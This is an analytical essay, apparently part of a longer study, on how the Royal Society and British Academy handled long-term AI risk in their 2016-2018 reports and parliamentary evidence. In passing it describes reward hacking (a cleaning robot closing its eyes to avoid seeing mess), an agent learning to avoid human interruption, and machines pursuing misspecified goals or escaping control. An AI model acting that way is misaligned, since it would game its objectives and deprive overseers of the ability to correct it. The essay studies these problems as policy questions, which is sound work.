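Section 6.3 is about robustness, a system's ability to keep working properly in unfamiliar conditions. Developers usually train a system on part of their data and test it on the rest. The Society pointed out that this method fails if the real world differs from both parts. The problem is worse for a system that keeps learning after release, because its behaviour changes and nobody can check each change before it affects users.

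The section describes two remedies. Developers can train a system to cope with the worst data it could encounter, which guarantees a minimum level of performance but may make the system too cautious in ordinary conditions. Alternatively, the system can compare its surroundings with those in which it was trained, and raise an alarm or act more carefully if they differ. The Society considered robustness particularly important because developers can copy a small change to many machines at once, along with any mistake in it.

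This is a serious discussion of a real safety problem. It would also be relevant to an advanced system, though it assumes that the system is trying to do the right thing and may fail.

Section 6.8, "Security and control", is mostly about phones and household appliances that hackers might take over. The question printed beneath its heading is how to prevent cyber-attacks, and the Society called for research to keep systems under the control of their "rightful user". The section addresses something like Bostrom's concern only in a later sentence, which proposes that research into safety and control "could seek to address the unintended consequences of machine learning ..." but gives no example of such a consequence and no method for preventing one.

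Ensuring that only the rightful user can control a machine is different from solving the control problem. A password and good encryption can keep a stranger from giving the machine orders, but they do not help if it follows its owner's instructions in a way the owner never wanted, or if it has reasons to avoid correction.

Even that one sentence had no effect on the chapter's final recommendation, which lists seven research areas: interpretability, robustness, privacy, fairness, causality, human-machine interaction and security. The word "control" no longer appears there or in the same list in the executive summary.

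It did not come up again when Claire Craig, the Society's director of science policy, presented the report in November 2017 at a debate on whether machine learning was an opportunity or a threat. The Foundation for Science and Technology (2017), which held the debate, recorded Craig's remarks on public engagement, health and the five areas in which the report recommended action. Craig's slides list "Security" under research, without "control". Another slide gives questions that people ask about new technologies in general, including "Who is in control?" and what the unanticipated consequences might be. The Society recognised these as reasonable questions about any innovation, but did not list them for research as a technical problem about machines.

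### The research agenda and the work on AI safety

Other researchers had already started to describe such problems in technical terms. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, divided the work into four parts. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validity means making sure that a system that meets its specification does not behave in unwanted ways. Security means keeping intruders out, and control means making sure that people can correct a system once it is running. The paper applied all four to existing systems and to possible superintelligent ones.

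Three of these words, verification, security and control, also appear in the Society's section headings, but validity does not. Bostrom's example of the machine that paralyses people's faces is a problem of validity. The machine meets its specification exactly, so verification would find nothing wrong.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, is an even better comparison. It appeared ten months before the Society's report and dealt with accidents in ordinary machine learning. It argued that people could work on these accidents without imagining extreme scenarios. A group looking only five to ten years ahead could therefore have used the paper without taking any position on superintelligence.

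The table compares each area in chapter 6 with the two papers.

| Area in the Society's chapter 6 | What the Society wanted | Nearest match in the safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Results that people can understand and question | *Concrete Problems* mentions transparency as a related problem outside its main list |
| Verification and robustness | Confidence in a system that meets unfamiliar data | Close match with both papers |
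| Privacy | Ways to use data without exposing individuals | A related problem outside the main list |
| Fairness and real-world data | Clean data and decisions free of discrimination | A related problem outside the main list |
| Causality | Methods that separate causes from correlations | No direct match |
| Human-machine interaction | Systems that people can work with safely | Partial match with work on human oversight |
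| Security and control | Protection from attack, with one sentence on unintended consequences | Close match on security, little on control |

Most of the topics central to the Society's agenda were peripheral in *Concrete Problems*. Amodei and colleagues described five problems, using a cleaning robot as their example, and chapter 6 of the Society's report discusses only one of them at any length.

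That one is robustness. Section 6.3 describes how a robot that learned to clean offices may behave dangerously in a factory.

Another problem is safe exploration. The robot should try different ways of mopping, but not try putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. Chapter 6 leaves this out, although the Royal Society covered part of it in an earlier chapter about data. It recommended letting robots practise in simulations when a real collision would be expensive, and warned that a simulation might miss important features of the real world.

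The robot may also cause harmful side effects. If it has to move a box across a room and a vase is in the quickest path, it may break the vase because nobody told it that vases matter. The Society gave one hypothetical example of this kind, in which data showed that angry people buy more of a certain product, so a company seeking the highest profit would promote stories that make people angry. The anger is a side effect of a goal that leaves out something people value. But the Society discussed it as an undesirable influence on consumers, and did not conclude more generally that any incomplete goal could cause similar trouble.

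The Society explained that some systems learn by trying to maximise a reward, but it did not mention reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to collect the reward without doing the job. For example, a robot rewarded whenever it sees no mess could close its eyes. The report's page on AlphaGo celebrated the same kind of ingenuity. The program had won with moves that a human player would have had only a one in 10,000 chance of making, and Go experts found them beautiful. An unexpected way of winning is welcome in a board game, because the rules define winning completely, but elsewhere it may show that the makers wrote the rules badly.

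The remaining problem is how to supervise a machine when people cannot check everything it does. The Society often discussed having a "human in the loop" and asked how to combine human intelligence with machine learning. It did not ask how a machine could learn to behave well from the few actions a person has time to inspect.

The chapter also has nothing about machines that resist interruption. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, illustrated the problem with a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn a larger reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it in, and it loses the reward. The robot may learn to stay indoors even on dry days to avoid interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong showed mathematically that some common learning methods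 do not have this flaw and that others need only a small change to avoid it. Their result applied to simple systems, but it showed that research on control could start before AGI existed.

The way the Society chose subjects helps explain the gaps. It selected research that would directly address public concerns and so maintain confidence in machine learning, and it acknowledged that the list was not exhaustive. People were already worried about privacy, discrimination and accidents, but hardly anyone outside the field had heard of reward hacking. Starting from public concerns is a sensible way to find out what will make a technology acceptable, but it tends to miss faults that only specialists have noticed.

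### Why the Society opposed governance of machine learning as such

The report's firmest statement about regulation is its recommendation that it is "not appropriate to set up governance structures for machine learning per se." The Royal Society wanted a new framework for deciding who may use which data, and for what, and was already working on one with the British Academy. It treated the behaviour of trained systems as a separate question, for which it preferred to rely on the rules of each sector.

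The report gave three reasons against a single set of rules for machine learning. First, machine learning algorithms are computer programs with an enormous range of uses, so one set of rules for all of them would be as odd and intrusive as one for all programming. Second, many of those uses are uncontroversial, such as planning a journey or running a warehouse more efficiently. Third, where serious questions do arise, the answers depend on the setting, so transport bodies should judge driverless cars, medical regulators diagnostic software, and financial regulators lending.

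The Society accepted that existing laws predated many of the new uses of machine learning, and that some sectors might need new rules. It also hoped that technical advances would solve some problems without regulation.

This is a good argument for the systems of 2017. An error in a program that recommends films has little in common with an error in one that reads medical scans, and a regulator who understands medicine is better placed to deal with the second. A general AI regulator might have spent much of its time on harmless software.

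The argument works much less well for AGI. A system that can do almost any intellectual task does not belong to any one sector. The danger that Bostrom described could also arise during development, before a hospital or bank used the system, when no sector's regulator would be responsible for it. The claim that rules for machine learning would have to cover every program is also weak here. Britain has special rules for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and it does not apply them to all of biology. A government could similarly regulate only the most capable AI systems.

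The Society neither considered nor rejected this possibility. It based its recommendation on a view of machine learning as a collection of narrow tools. Someone could quote the recommendation as the Society's verdict on whether to regulate AGI, but none of the reasons for it concern AGI.

### What dropped out between 2015 and 2017

The foreword to the Royal Society's 2015 conference report acknowledged the debate about AI and humanity. The 2017 report opens with public discussion of intelligent machines, which ranges from hopes of saved lives, progress on climate change and trillions of dollars in economic growth to worries that machines will change the nature of work and shape people's everyday choices. This opening omits the debate about humanity, although Hauser, who had co-written the 2015 foreword, belonged to the working group.

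The report also drops both the question about existential threats from a superintelligence and Bostrom's recommendation to establish a field of research on the control problem. The closest it comes to either is the sentence about unintended consequences.

The 2017 report has much more than the conference report about DeepMind's achievements, including AlphaGo, which gets a two-page feature, and a system that cut the energy needed to cool Google's data centres by 40%. Unlike the conference report, it does not mention that the company was trying to build AGI. It keeps one of Hassabis's points without naming him, listing the difficulty of transferring knowledge between settings among the limitations of machine learning.

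The 2017 report cites the conference report twice, once on how search engines work and once as the starting point for meetings with six industries, including pharmaceuticals and law. Neither citation uses the conference report's section on the longer term.

Some of this change is to be expected, because the earlier document only recorded speakers' views and the later one needed Council's approval. There is no published draft of the 2017 report to show whether a passage on long-term risk was cut, but the dates suggest that none was. Council approved the terms of reference three months before the conference report came out, so the project had probably dropped the subject before drafting began.

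The report's scope does not easily explain one other sentence. After discussing filter bubbles, power and the effects of growing up with intelligent machines, the Royal Society wrote that the impact of machine learning on society "will likely be subtle", and that nobody could yet predict the consequences with any certainty. These claims fit together poorly, because someone who cannot predict the consequences has little basis for expecting them to be subtle. Expecting a subtle impact also conflicts with the opening chapter, which calls the technology potentially transformative.

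### How the press presented the launch

In its press release, the Society called for "careful stewardship" over the next ten years so that everyone in Britain would benefit. Donnelly's institute, the Wellcome Trust Centre for Human Genetics, reproduced the text as *Machine learning requires careful stewardship says Royal Society* (2017). The release covers skills, data, public attitudes and research, but does not mention AGI or any debate about machines escaping human control.

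Journalists themselves brought in that debate. IBTimes UK presented the report as an antidote to fearmongering about the future dangers of AI. One of the key points at the top of its story was that humans will always be in control, because AI is meant to aid people, not replace them.

The Royal Society expected machine learning to assist workers more often than it replaced them in many settings, but it limited this prediction to the short and medium term. It also called for research to keep systems under their users' control, which suggests it did not take that control for granted.

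By contrast, the trade publication Computing ran the headline *Royal Society warns of the dangers of unchecked AI and machine learning*, which made the report sound alarming. The story also mentioned Elon Musk's warning that machines would make people obsolete unless people merged with them. But the remarks it quoted from the launch were about data governance, fairness and how much regulation different industries would need. IBTimes UK quoted the same remarks, from Donnelly's press conference.

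One publication used the report to calm fears about the future of AI and another used it to support them, although the Society had not assessed those fears. Both journalists evidently thought their readers would want to know the report's position on them. A paragraph in the report weighing the arguments would have made it harder to attribute either position to the Society.

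## Joint reports and the British Academy's own work

At the end of June 2017, two months after the machine learning report, the Royal Society and the British Academy published *Data management and use* (Leyser and Richardson, 2017), a 95-page report with proposals for governing data. Both of its co-chairs had worked on the machine learning project. Ottoline Leyser FRS had led the Core Group that set the project's scope, and Genevra Richardson FBA had refereed the machine learning report.

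### The data governance report

The academies took their model from the way fertility treatment was governed. After the birth of the first test-tube baby, the Warnock Commission studied the ethical questions and recommended a permanent authority to advise on them. The British Academy thought data might be harder to govern, because it affects everybody every day and people's views depend on who uses it and for what.

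According to the British Academy's press release for the report, *New governance needed for data use in 21st Century* (2017), existing arrangements provided much of what was needed. But organisations kept finding new ways to use data, which made it difficult to define which data was sensitive. Regulation had also developed separately in each sector. In a blog post with the same title as the report, *Data management and use* (2017), Richardson warned that nobody was paying enough attention to the consequences of connecting data across sectors.

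The academies' first recommendation was a set of principles. The overarching one was that systems for governing data should promote human flourishing. According to the British Academy's *The importance of governance in today's data driven world*, this includes wellbeing and the need of individuals and communities to thrive, and the working group kept it broad on purpose. The four practical principles under it were that data governance should protect individual and collective rights, make trade-offs openly and inclusively, learn from success and failure, and strengthen existing democratic governance.

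The other recommendation was an independent body to act as steward of the whole system. The lawyer Robert Bond (2017), in *Data Management and Use*, summarised the three functions that the academies thought successful governance required:

- **Anticipate, monitor and evaluate:** consider alternative futures, manage risks, keep pace with change and review performance.
- **Build practices and set standards:** improve good practice and spread it quickly between sectors.
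- **Clarify, enforce and remedy:** gather evidence, debate and decide, then act through permissions, incentives, penalties and remedies for harm.

The new body would have worked alongside regulators such as the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, rather than doing all of this itself. The press release describes a milder task for it, proposing solutions where tensions arise. The academies wanted the body to be independent, lasting and close to decision-makers. But as Bond pointed out, they did not recommend where it should sit, who should pay for it or what legal status it should have.

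### What a report about data leaves out

Rules about data govern what information goes into a system and how people use the results. They suit harms such as a breach of privacy or a lender's reliance on biased records, which arise when somebody has collected, shared or used data badly. In Bostrom's argument the harm comes from the machine's goal, and checking only the data could miss that kind of fault. The makers of the machine that paralyses people's faces into smiles could have trained it entirely on accurate data, collected lawfully and with consent. The warehouse robot described by Orseau and Armstrong, which learns to stay indoors because people interrupt it outside, might handle no personal data at all.

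Some capable systems need hardly any data from the outside world. DeepMind's AlphaZero became strong at chess by playing against itself, so it generated its own examples. Data rules could still have some effect on advanced AI, since many systems learn from huge collections of text, images or records, and a regulator could restrict access to those. But the academies proposed clear rules to give people the confidence to innovate, not to limit what machines could do.

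Participants in the project's founding seminar in July 2016 recognised that the subject was larger than data. *Connecting debates on the governance of data and its uses*, the British Academy and Royal Society's record of the discussion, includes questions about how to audit algorithms that keep changing as they learn, and whether the Home Secretary would be accountable if an AI system wrongly refused someone entry at the border. The record does not represent either academy's views.

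They also thought that privacy might matter less in future than freedom and autonomy. By autonomy they meant a person's ability to decide how to live without intrusion, which might suffer if algorithms predicted everyone's behaviour. Bostrom worried about the autonomy of machines. The two concerns are connected, because people who could not correct a superintelligence would also lose their own autonomy, but people who start by discussing data will consider human autonomy first.

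The choice of subject probably also affected who took part. The academies' call for evidence received 18 submissions, at least seven from organisations working mainly on health and medicine. Others came from the Information Commissioner's Office, the campaign group Privacy International and the Royal Statistical Society. None came from a research centre on existential risk. Such centres had little reason to answer a call about data, and without them the working group was less likely to hear that the definition was too narrow.

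### Whether the new body could have studied long-term risk

The function of considering alternative futures, which in Bond's summary had no five- or ten-year limit, could have included long-term AI risk. A body with that task might reasonably have asked what would happen if a company built AGI and nobody could correct it. The body would also have worked across all sectors. This would have helped with a gap in the machine learning report, in which the Royal Society had rejected a general framework for machine learning and relied on each sector's regulators.

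Antony Walker, a member of the working group and deputy chief executive of the technology trade association techUK, said in the press release that people would need "full control over such machines" as they came to live and work alongside them. He thought the stewardship body could help to secure that control and head off risks from the development of AI.

Walker's comment comes closer to the control problem than the Royal Society's concern, two months earlier, with keeping machines under the control of their "rightful user". But it was one member's comment, and its examples were narrow systems that played Go, flew aircraft and translated speech. The co-chairs' statements in the same press release were about data. The academies printed Walker's comment, which suggests that they did not find it embarrassing, but they did not make it a recommendation.

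The proposal had a more basic weakness as a response to Bostrom. Learning from failure offers much less protection if the first serious failure leaves people unable to correct the machine. It is sensible for a hospital that shares records carelessly, because the hospital can apologise, compensate patients and change its procedures. The Warnock model has a similar limit, since that inquiry began after the first test-tube baby had been born and could study a technique that already worked. Leyser did say in the press release that societies need to act early when technology changes rapidly, which applies to AGI at least as well as to data. The proposed body could have followed that advice, but none of its three functions required it to.

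### From the seminars to a government centre

On 16 October 2017 the British Academy and the Royal Society held a seminar on what the stewardship body should do first. Their note of the discussion again has the same title as the report, *Data management and use*, and carries a disclaimer like the one on the 2016 record. Its examples come from health, cities, consumer services and national security. Participants talked, for instance, about explaining to patients how researchers anonymise their records and about using data to find rogue landlords. The passage on national security concerns information about suspects, whom the agencies can hardly ask for consent, and does not deal with weapons that choose their own targets.

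The note also has a short passage on foresight. Participants saw a need for a deliberative body that would draw on many disciplines to examine ethical problems before they arrived. The Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds social research, was planning a convention to look at medium- and long-term issues independently of government. So some of the job of considering alternative futures was apparently already moving away from the body the academies had proposed. ("Long-term" here need not have meant AGI. The convention was to deal with the ethical and social issues raised by data, AI and related technologies.)

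The government announced its own body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, in the budget of 22 November 2017. The Centre was to make sure that new uses of AI and data were "safe, ethical and ground-breaking". Theresa May, then prime minister, outlined the plans at Davos in January 2018. Richardson welcomed them as following the academies' joint recommendations, and the British Academy described the Centre as partly a direct response to the report.

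The academies had proposed a steward for data, and the government widened the new Centre's subject to include AI. "Safe" innovation in AI could include work on the control problem, but it could equally mean safer driverless cars and fairer lending decisions. The announcement neither gave the Centre responsibility for long-term risk nor ruled it out, and only the Centre's later terms of reference and programme of work could show whether it ever took the subject on. The Centre's connection with the academies is therefore not evidence that they had found an institution to work on long-term risk.

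The academies themselves went on discussing data. According to the British Academy, their next seminar in the project, held with techUK on 3 October 2018, was about data ownership, rights and controls.

### The 2018 review of AI and work

By then the two academies had also published a joint review of research on employment. It came out on 11 September 2018, the day of Joseph Stiglitz's lecture in the "You and AI" series. In the British Academy's *The future of work is in our hands* (2018), the academies warned that eye-catching figures on job losses could give the false impression that AI would end work.

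For the Royal Society and British Academy's *The impact of artificial intelligence on work*, the consultancy Frontier Economics collected more than 160 documents published in English since 2000, ranging from journal articles to consultants' reports, and selected 47 for detailed review. It also interviewed four experts, including the chief economist of the Bank of England. The academies added what they had learned from two workshops, one titled "is this time different?" Nick Jennings, who had sat on the 2015 panel with Bostrom, was one of the five outside reviewers of Frontier's work.

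Estimates of the number of jobs at risk varied widely, mainly because researchers counted in different ways. A 2013 study of 702 American occupations assessed each occupation as a whole and put 47% of US employment in its high-risk category. Later studies divided occupations into tasks, since a computer might take over an accountant's bookkeeping but not the meetings with clients, and tended to find fewer jobs at risk. For Britain, one such study estimated 10% and another 30%. The academies took 10–30% as the emerging consensus for the next two decades, but thought such figures were most useful for starting a discussion about which jobs might be vulnerable.

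They expected AI to change work but not to end it. To explain why, they drew on a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In this model, a machine that replaces workers also makes goods cheaper, so people buy more of them and firms may need more workers to meet the demand. New kinds of task also appear, and further investment in machines raises productivity again. In the long run, these effects can make up for the jobs lost.

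The long-run benefits may be slow to reach workers, though. During part of the Industrial Revolution, British wages stagnated while output per worker rose. The academies thought the transition would be hardest on people in lower-paid work. One study they cited put the potential risk of automation at up to 46% for British workers with GCSE-level education (the school exams taken at about 16) or less, but only about 12% for graduates. They therefore saw widening inequality as one of the greatest challenges.

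AGI appears in a box of definitions, in almost the same words the Royal Society had used in 2017 to defer discussion of it, and again without a source. This time the British Academy also put its name to the deferral.

The deferral is harder to defend in a review of work than it was in the machine learning report. Müller and Bostrom's survey had defined human-level machines by the jobs they could do, and its median date for a 50% chance of such machines was 2040, only two years beyond the academies' two-decade horizon. The survey had serious flaws, but the review relied on other forecasts that the academies also considered weak. They noted that projections of job losses often depended on a few opinion-gathering exercises.

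AGI would also undermine the reasoning behind the review's reassurance. New tasks create jobs for people only if people can do them better or more cheaply than machines. If a machine could learn each new task as well as a person, demand for goods might rise without a matching rise in demand for workers. The academies could have explained this limit on their conclusion in a paragraph, without discussing human extinction.

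### The British Academy's own programme

One might have expected the British Academy to approach the subject differently, because much of the argument about superintelligence is philosophical. Whether great intelligence is compatible with any goal depends on the relation between reason and values, which philosophers have debated for centuries. The philosopher Huw Price, a fellow of the Academy, also had a direct interest in the danger and had helped to found a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge.

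The British Academy's main public programme on AI in these years was a season of free events that it organised with the Royal Society from January to March 2017. The Academy's *Will robots take over?* (2017) lists debates on robot law, relationships with robots, the threat to society and the future of work. The season also included an evening for adults on love and sex with robots, and a conversation with the writers of the television drama *Humans*.

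Several of these events were about machine ethics in a broad sense. For the debate on robot law, the organisers asked what happens if "a faithful servant disobeys", and who is to blame when things go wrong. Their examples included unmanned military machines, which the Royal Society left out of its machine learning report a few months later.

The debate in Bristol on 1 March dealt with long-term risk directly. In the British Academy's *Does AI pose a threat to society?* (2017), the organisers linked the robot takeovers of Hollywood films to a fear that machines would eventually surpass people in general intelligence. They then asked whether AI was really a risk, given that current technology was "nowhere near those science fiction scenarios". This wording presents the gap between current technology and those scenarios as a reason to doubt the risk. It also associates the warning with films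 rather than the philosophers and scientists who had argued for it.

Claire Craig, the Royal Society's director of policy, chaired the debate. The panellists were Christian List FBA, a philosopher and political scientist; Maja Pantic, a professor of computing; Samantha Payne, the chief executive of Open Bionics; and Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics. Before the debate, Winfield told TechSPARK that AI was not going to take over the world and that "we can be sure of that".

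Robohub's *Does AI pose a threat to society?* (2017) reproduces Winfield's opening statement, which dismisses an out-of-control superintelligence as a fantasy. Winfield recalled telling a journalist in 2009 that it was no surprise scientists were meeting to discuss robot ethics. The Sunday paper then ran a headline about scientists who feared a revolt of killer robots. The story is a good warning about newspaper coverage, but it is irrelevant to whether Bostrom's premises are true.

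Winfield argued for ordinary safety engineering. People trust passenger aircraft because regulators set high standards and investigators find out why crashes happen, so Winfield wanted a similar system for driverless cars. Winfield was also leading work on a technical standard under which it should always be possible to find out why a robot or AI system made a particular decision. These are practical proposals for existing machines, and being able to inspect a machine's decisions could help with later ones too. But learning from accidents, the standard engineer's reply to Bostrom, works only if people have a chance to try again after a failure.

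The debate included questions from the audience, and the British Academy published a recording two weeks later. This is good evidence that the Academy was willing to discuss a machine takeover in public. Winfield was one of four panellists and did not speak for the Academy, so the debate is not evidence that it shared his opinion of the idea.

The subject came up again in autumn 2018, when the Academy's magazine interviewed Margaret Boden FBA. The interview, *Thinking intelligently about artificial intelligence* (2018), opens with the question of when machines will take over the planet. Boden replies that they will not, though they might find solutions "which don't suit us". The British Academy's website groups the interview with three other articles, all about work. One introduces the joint review, another is about how professionals serve their customers, and the third is a history of women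 whose jobs disappeared because of new technology.

Employment was still a theme in 2021. A footnote in the British Academy's *Digital Society Introduction* lists a project from that year with University College London called *AI and the Future of Work*.

The British Academy raised the question of superintelligence in public, but there is no sign that it took up the subject in its own research or advice. Five web searches for its work on superintelligence, existential risk and machine ethics found no working group, report or project that assessed the danger. The search was limited and did not include a systematic reading of the Academy's journal, its archive of lectures and events, or its projects from 2019 to 2021. It could easily have missed a single lecture or article, but was much less likely to miss a full policy report.

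## Evidence given to Parliament, 2016 to 2018

The academies chose the subjects of their own reports and events, but committee members decide what to ask at a parliamentary hearing. In May 2016 a group of MPs directly asked a Royal Society representative whether AI might get out of control.

The MPs sat on the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, a cross-party select committee that questions witnesses and publishes recommendations to the government. According to its report *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), the inquiry followed the government's failure to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. In written evidence, the government replied that experts and bodies including the national academies were discussing the technology's wider effects. When the committee asked about the government's own role, the government promised to keep working with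 the academies and others on ethics and governance. Ministers were therefore relying partly on the academies for advice, so they were less likely to hear about a danger that the academies left out.

### Donnelly's letter of April 2016

Peter Donnelly, who chaired the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, wrote to the committee on 27 April, four weeks before the hearing. In the letter, which the Royal Society (2016) published, he described AI as a broad term for a range of technologies and applications. He noted that AGI received significant media attention, but wrote that it was "still some time from being developed". He expected machine learning to have a much greater effect on society over the next five to ten years.

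This is the earliest version of the sentence that the Society repeated in its 2017 report and both academies repeated in their 2018 review of work. Like the later versions, it has no source. When Donnelly wrote the letter, the machine learning project was five months old and the working group was still consulting the public. The deferral therefore looks more like the group's starting assumption than its conclusion.

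Donnelly did mention "challenges and risks", but he traced them to the social, legal and ethical questions that machine learning raised, and thought the right response would depend on how people used it. He brought up AGI himself but said only that it was some way off, without mentioning loss of control or the scientists who feared it. Had he not raised AGI, that omission would mean little in a two-page letter that was mainly an offer of help and included an invitation to a roundtable with the group.

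### What MPs asked the Royal Society's witness

Nick Jennings, who had shared a panel with Bostrom a year earlier, represented the working group at the hearing on 24 May. He gave evidence alongside Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority; Stephen Muggleton, a professor of machine learning at Imperial College London; and Philip Nelson, the chair of Research Councils UK, which represented the public bodies that fund research.

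Jennings's answers had more authority than a private opinion because he appeared on behalf of the group. But he gave them on the spot, so the Society's Council could not have approved them in advance.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) begins with the subject that Donnelly had set aside. The chair, Nicola Blackwood, quoted Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon", contrasted it with the view that general AI was decades away, and asked Jennings what would be realistic. He replied that narrow AI was already part of everyday life, giving two examples Donnelly had also used, Facebook's friend suggestions and voice recognition on phones. He said that general AI, of the kind seen in films, was "an extremely long way away", a stronger claim than Donnelly's "some time".

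Jim Dowd, a Labour MP, came closer to the control problem when he asked how to ensure that a system which learns and adapts was learning what people had intended. Muggleton answered that engineers needed a way to find exactly where a system had failed so that they could retrain it. Dowd then pointed out that even ordinary software is rarely released without faults, and asked what safeguards could work for software that keeps changing.

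Jennings replied that engineers who are willing to pay for the best tools can prove that a program that stays the same will do certain things and never do others. He said scientists did not yet have a general way to do this for adaptive systems, and that the area needed basic research. Nelson agreed that the problem was fundamental.

Even a perfect method of proof would show only that a machine meets its specification, not that the specification is what people wanted. Dowd had asked whether the machine was learning what people intended, a question that covers both issues.

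Graham Stringer, another Labour MP, then apologised for asking "the 'Terminator' question". In that film, a weapons system called Skynet becomes self-aware and turns on humanity. Stringer asked whether there was any danger, even in the middle distance, of AI getting out of control in that way.

Buckingham thought it would be unwise to rule out enormous changes over a very long time, but worried that science fiction would distract people from jobs and growth. Jennings said nobody in the room would be troubled by such a thing in their lifetime. He said the leap from existing techniques was too difficult and "we just do not know how to do it".

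The younger people in the room could expect to live into the 2060s or beyond, so this was a very confident forecast. Jennings's reason for it supports uncertainty at least as well as a long delay, since people who don't know how to build something also don't know how many steps remain. Stringer had asked about a film, though, and a researcher can reasonably doubt that a weapon will become self-aware and decide to kill everyone. Bostrom's argument doesn't require self-awareness, only a very capable machine with the wrong goal. But Jennings had already said much the same about general AI in reply to Blackwood, so the wording of Stringer's question only partly explains his confidence.

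Stringer asked twice more whether it might happen in the distant future. Nelson said that the future was hard to predict, and that if people used and regulated the technology properly, "those scenarios are headed off right away". He had just agreed that nobody knew how to verify such systems, but no one asked him how to regulate them properly.

Near the end, Dowd asked whether engineers could build in something like the novelist Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which put avoiding harm to people above every other instruction. Neither witness said whether this was possible. Buckingham remarked that Asimov's stories explore how those laws break down, and Nelson said that a workshop held by the research councils had replaced them with five principles.

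### What Cotton-Barratt told the same committee

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Richard Moyes appeared on the second panel. Cotton-Barratt was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed. Moyes was from Article 36, an organisation that campaigns against unacceptable harm from weapons. Blackwood asked them, too, how close general-purpose machines were. Moyes said this was outside his expertise and spoke mostly about autonomous weapons.

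Cotton-Barratt told MPs that it was extremely hard to be confident about when AI would reach human level in almost all domains. Across several surveys, he said, the average expert gave this a 50% chance of happening by some point between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of happening in the 2020s. He warned that people who choose to work on AI may be optimistic about it, but they knew the technology better than outsiders, and he thought MPs should take their judgement seriously.

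He agreed with the first panel that the biggest changes might be decades away, but argued that something so important deserved attention anyway. Blackwood asked him whether it was too early to work on ways of verifying what learning systems would do, or whether too few people were doing it. He said it was mostly the second. He admitted that for most technologies it would be too early, because research gets easier once there is something to examine, but said AI was an exception, only because it might transform society so completely.

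Cotton-Barratt answered the engineers' objection that nobody can design safeguards for a machine that does not yet exist. He accepted that early research is less efficient but argued that the stakes could justify it anyway. His case depends on early research producing something useful, and he gave the committee no example of this. Two weeks later, the BBC reported on one, DeepMind's work with Oxford researchers on machines that people can safely interrupt.

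Chris Green, a Conservative MP, raised what he called value alignment and asked how anyone would match a system's values to human moral codes. Cotton-Barratt replied that many of the people concerned about the longer term were working on this. He said that once systems were too powerful for people to understand and monitor everything they did, their actions would still need to serve human interests. Researchers, he said, were at the stage of breaking the question into smaller ones.

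He advised MPs not to try to settle the long-term questions in law. But because rules tend to last, he suggested that legislators writing rules for existing systems should ask whether those rules would still work for much more powerful ones. He also wanted the government to support research. He said that reasonable people disagreed about whether it would be easy or hard to make machines act in line with human interests, but that nobody should assume it would be easy.

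### Where the two witnesses disagreed

Jennings and Cotton-Barratt both wanted more research on verifying systems that learn, and neither asked for a law on general AI. Jennings thought governments should regulate particular uses of AI, such as driverless cars, but not the underlying principles. The Royal Society took a similar position in its 2017 report.

Jennings and Cotton-Barratt differed more in the evidence they gave. Jennings, an experienced AI researcher, offered his own judgement, without a source or a range of dates. Cotton-Barratt reported the judgements of many researchers and pointed out a likely bias in them. If his surveys included Müller and Bostrom's, there was also a weakness he did not mention, its unrepresentative sample. Even so, MPs who heard only the first panel would not have learned that many specialists expected human-level AI within their lifetimes.

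Cotton-Barratt and Jennings also differed on what follows if general AI is far off. Cotton-Barratt did not think this was a reason to put off research on control. Jennings, who placed general AI in the distant future, treated its distance mainly as grounds for reassurance, but he still wanted to start talking to the public immediately. He contrasted the Warnock Commission on fertility treatment with the debate on genetically modified plants, where engagement had come too late. He evidently accepted that a distant technology can justify early work, but he did not apply the point to the danger Stringer had asked about.

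Jennings described his aim more openly afterwards. Evanson and Smith quoted him in *Imperial's Vice-Provost lends AI expertise to the House of Commons* as saying that some MPs and scientists had "outlined a scary future for AI", and that the witnesses had tried in part to "inject a bit more realism" into the discussion. The witnesses had also wanted to tell MPs about the benefits, particularly in healthcare.

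Using the word "realism" meant assuming that the warnings were unrealistic, which was the question at issue. Some of the scientists who had given the warnings, such as Hawking, were fellows of the Royal Society, and Jennings had appeared on behalf of one of the Society's working groups. He also told Imperial that the technologies behind AI might "evolve exponentially". He probably meant only that they would improve quickly, but even that is hard to reconcile with certainty about what cannot happen in a lifetime.

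### What the committee did with the evidence

The committee published its report on 12 October 2016, after receiving 67 written submissions and hearing 12 witnesses. It used both men's evidence, though mostly on other subjects:

| Subject | From Jennings | From Cotton-Barratt |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Algorithms depend on data, which people must obtain ethically and with consent | AI may improve healthcare, but it can extract more private information from the same data |
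| Transparency | Not quoted | Nobody really knows how AlphaGo beat the best human player, and people need ways to understand such decisions |
| Who should be involved | The public, from an early stage | AI researchers, social scientists, ethicists, industry and ministries |
| Britain's position | Good work is scattered and needs leadership, and too few people study computer science | Britain leads the world in studying the effects of advanced AI |

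Neither witness's forecast appears in the passage on general AI or in the chapter on ethics and law. The committee wrote that debate continued about when general AI might arrive and whether it was possible. It cited written evidence from the Royal Society, most likely Donnelly's letter, and from Huw Price, a British Academy fellow who had helped to found Cambridge's centre for the study of existential risk, to support its statement that nobody had yet developed such a system. It then quoted a warning by Hawking and three other scientists that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake ever".

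The committee mentioned the danger without assessing it. It reported that Hawking was worried but did not explain why a highly intelligent machine might be hard to control. The Royal Society told readers even less about the danger in its 2017 report.

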